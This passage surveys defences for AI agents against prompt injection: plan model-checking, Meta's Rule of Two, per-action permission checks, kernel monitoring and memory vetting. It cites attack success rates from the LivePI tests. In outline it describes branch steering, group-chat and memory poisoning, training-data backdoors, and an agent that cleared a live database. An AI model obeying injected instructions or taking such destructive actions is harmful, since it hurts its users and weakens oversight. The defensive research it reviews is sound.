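CaMeL checks each tool call when the agent is about to make it. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan first. It converts the plan into a map of every path the agent could take, and a program called a model checker looks for a path that breaks a rule. One of the rules concerns payments:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step on every path", and a tainted value is one from an untrusted source. The rule therefore forbids any payment whose recipient or amount an outsider could have chosen. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the steps that would lead to the violation, and the planning model tries to repair the plan before the agent acts.

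CaMeLoT can also enforce the order of steps, such as requiring a manager's approval before a payment, or require that a step eventually happens. It is therefore one of the few defences against injection that also deals directly with unsafe sequences of calls. CaMeL still has to check some rules when the plan runs, such as whether two payments of €900 together exceed the employer's limit, because the amounts may not be available beforehand. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

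The payment rule shows why rules are difficult to write. An expenses assistant that followed it could never pay a hotel invoice, because the amount on the invoice always comes from outside. The employer would need an exception, perhaps for small payments to accounts that its finance department has already verified.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, but CaMeL's planning model is not allowed to do this. Foerster and colleagues had the model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models without this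 protection.

An attacker still can't add a step to these plans but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advert imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because the plan included dealing with such notices. Rules help little here because the same kind of click can close an advert or delete a file. Checking the page's code or asking a second model can catch some of these deceptions. But neither gives a guarantee like CaMeL's against added steps, which is a serious gap for a browser agent with its user's logins.

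### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a simpler design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two*, in October 2025. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader, because its third property includes making changes as well as sending data. It therefore covers an agent that deletes files after reading instructions to do so in a hostile email.

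The expenses assistant has all three properties. Its employer could have one session read the hotel's email and another make the payment. The second session would still use a value that a stranger supplied, so the split helps only if ordinary software limits what passes between the sessions, for instance to a single number.

Any two of the properties can still be dangerous together. As far as anyone has reported, Replit's agent had access to a sensitive database and could change it, but had read no hostile text, so the Rule of Two would have allowed it to run. An agent with no access to private data can do damage by following a stranger's instructions if it can change a public website. A developer who doesn't count saved notes as untrusted input could follow the rule in every session and still miss a poisoned memory.

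### Checking each action

Other defences check an agent's actions before it takes them, without changing its design. Progent, for example, compares each tool call with a set of permissions based on the user's request. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe tested it against an attack adapted to Progent. With a small open model, Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, at 2.6%. They tried only one type of handwritten attack on one weak model, so they say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't prove it.

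The bigger problem may be that defences can stop agents from completing their tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo. But on the more open-ended AgentDyn tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. With ROPE, which tracks whether an important value came from the user, the completion rate was 43.3% and attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

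#### LivePI

Most of these results come from simulated tools. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran OpenClaw on a real server with working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet containing a small balance. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models. The attacks aimed to steal information, weaken security settings, run a stranger's code or transfer money. Overall success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they varied much more by where the agent found the instruction:

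| Model | Group chat (15 attacks) | Email (50) | Files on the server (50) | Code repositories (4) | Public web posts (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% |

The group chat attacks worked every time because OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user. Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have made the same mistake. Correcting the label would fix this, and is much easier than retraining five models.

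Zhao and colleagues then tested a two-layer defence on GPT-5.3-Codex. The first layer checks text for suspicious patterns before the model reads it. The second uses fixed rules to allow each tool call, block it or send it to a person for review, based on the details of the call and whether the agent has read untrusted content. The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. Of 899 tool calls on harmless tasks, the defence blocked one and sent eight for review.

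This is encouraging, but Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules with the test environment in mind, and they warn against treating the result as general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped when the software sent it for review, so the zero result depends on a person refusing the request.

#### Enforcement in the operating system

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which monitors the agent's programs from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and compares what they do with what the user asked for. If a program starts doing something unrelated to the task, such as sending out a file of passwords, Argus stops it and notifies the agent, which can then try another way.

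An attacker can't get past Argus just by rewording an instruction, because the agent still has to open the file or make the connection. In 126 attack runs, Argus blocked 74.1% of attacks on average, ranging from 61% to 100% depending on the model. Agents kept about 97% to 98% of their usefulness on harmless tasks. That is an unusually small loss, but about a quarter of the attacks got through. Argus monitors behaviour, not its cause, so it might also stop a backdoor or an accident, though the tests covered only injection. It is probably less help against a fraudulent payment through a website the agent is supposed to use, because the payment would look like ordinary network traffic.

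### Permissions and isolation

In its submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026) divides an agent system into four layers: the model, its tools, the software that runs the loop, and the environment everything runs in. It argues that most security tests concentrate on the model, although the last two layers determine how much damage a failure can do. The same injection can succeed against the same model in a locked-down environment and in one full of passwords, but it can do much more damage in the second.

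The principle of least privilege can also apply within a tool, by limiting which emails an agent can read or which accounts it can pay. The employer could let the expenses assistant search only for messages about the current trip, and pay only accounts that the finance department has verified. The assistant then couldn't pay an impostor's account, whether the bank details came from an email, a poisoned note or a browser page. However, a worker staying at a new hotel would have to wait for the department to verify the hotel's account.

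Isolation limits what the agent can reach outside its task. Anthropic recommends restricting which files and network connections the agent can access, and keeping the memory of one session from leaking into another. Network limits would help against Hu and colleagues' backdoor, because a command to download a program from the attacker's server fails if the agent can't connect to that server. They help less when data can leave through a permitted service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected instruction can make it put private data in a plausible message.

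Limits on totals can catch some sequences of calls that each look harmless. Li and colleagues suggest caps on the number of payments or deletions, and rules based on the combined risk of an agent's actions. Such a rule could stop the second of two €900 payments.

Narrow permissions suit an agent with one job. Anthropic acknowledges that a general assistant needs broader access by design, which makes its security more dependent on the other layers of defence.

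### Approval, undo and logs

Asking a person to approve a serious action could in principle stop any of the four risks, but only if the person reads the request. Few of the developers in Anthropic's study refused a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic and Li et al. both warn that frequent requests can cause fatigue.

Agents could ask for approval less often. Li and colleagues suggest that users set a level of risk above which the agent must ask, and that they receive occasional summaries of everything else. LivePI's rules sent only about one harmless call in 112 for review. People would probably take such rare requests more seriously, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

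Anthropic also recommends showing the user a plan before the agent starts, since one short plan is easier to judge than a stream of separate approval requests. This works well against mistakes in the overall approach, but less well against an injection the agent reads later, unless the software holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does.

An agent can also ask the user when it is unsure. According to Anthropic, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as in the simplest. That may prevent some accidents, such as deleting emails that match either of two conditions when the user meant only those that match both. But asking doesn't defend against injection, and Ma and colleagues cite research in which putting an agent into a state of asking for clarification made it much more vulnerable to attack.

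Being able to undo actions helps most with accidents. Replit's customer and PocketOS recovered their data from backups, and a delay before permanent deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Neither measure helps once an agent has emailed a passport scan to a stranger. The software therefore has to distinguish irreversible actions from reversible ones, and the Model Context Protocol lets a tool's provider mark the tool as destructive. But how serious an action is often depends on the circumstances, as when Replit's agent cleared a live database.

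Logs help an investigator find the cause of an attack, but they don't prevent one by themselves. Anthropic suggests keeping them in the software that runs the agent's loop, because every action passes through it. For a delayed attack, the logs have to go back to the session in which the agent saved the hostile text.

### Vetting data and memories

Defences that operate while an agent is working come too late to keep hostile documents out of its training data. Developers can record where each document came from and check that it hasn't changed, as the maintainers of six of the ten datasets did after Carlini and colleagues' warning. This check keeps out pages that were replaced after being listed, but not pages that were already hostile when listed. A few hundred documents are sometimes enough to plant a simple backdoor, so a filter that removes 99% of an attacker's 50,000 documents could still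 fail.

Good records of training data sources make repair easier. A developer that discovers a hostile source can remove it before the next training run and identify which earlier models were trained on it. A company that only uses the model can't do this, so it has to rely on the supplier's records and on limiting what the agent can do.

Tools need similar checks. Anthropic keeps a directory of connectors it has reviewed and advises users to try others in an isolated environment first. It points out that a remote tool can change after a user starts using it, while a program on the user's own computer stays at the version they installed.

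Anthropic points out that an agent's defences examine a document when it arrives, but not when the agent acts weeks later on a note about it saved in memory. The simplest defence is to save nothing after reading untrusted text. This worked well in Das and colleagues' tests, but it also made the assistant forget useful things.

A less drastic approach would be to save each note with a record of its source. CaMeL's labels could in principle work this way, so that bank details from a hotel's email in March would still count as untrusted in June. But the system would have to keep the labels whenever it copied or summarised a note. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, a similar system, treats information with a missing label as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer but would cause more interruptions.

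Notes could also expire. If the expenses assistant deleted payment details after each trip, an impostor's account number would be gone when the worker returned three months later. Das and colleagues found that harmless sessions alone don't reliably make a poisoned note fade, so the software has to delete it. Expiry suits details that are easy to look up again, like an account number. For standing preferences, having the worker occasionally review a list would probably be less annoying, but it only works if the worker reads it.

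### The case for enforceable rules

Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's December 2025 statement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Like David C, they conclude that dependable safeguards have to come from outside the model.

Perplexity and Anthropic reached similar conclusions in their submissions to NIST. Li and colleagues, writing for Perplexity, call for at least one layer of ordinary code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces. Anthropic writes that no model will ever be perfectly robust, and that a system whose security depends on perfect behaviour will eventually fail. Both companies sell agents, and they benefit from this position because it shifts some of the responsibility from the model's developer to whoever sets up the tools and permissions, although it also requires them to admit to customers that their models can't be fully trusted.

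The argument is strong for actions that a rule can describe, such as paying an unknown account. It is weaker when the decision depends on meaning, because no simple rule can determine whether a hotel really needs a guest's passport details or whether a summary is fair. In an agent, the model will often have to make that judgement, so training still matters.

No one has tested rule-based defences as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested other defences. Narisetty and colleagues stress that researchers have tested rule-based defences mostly against fixed attacks, the same method that once made detectors look reliable. An attacker who can't change a rule may still find a harmful action that the rule allows.

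The two companies disagree about what NIST should do. Li and colleagues want it to publish a reference design with several layers of defence, which developers could use as a checklist. Anthropic would prefer NIST to focus on definitions and measurement, because official guidance on particular designs could entrench them before anyone knows which are best. That worry is reasonable for a design as complicated as CaMeL, but it is a less persuasive reason to delay basic limits such as payment caps, which work in much the same way whatever agent is making the payments.
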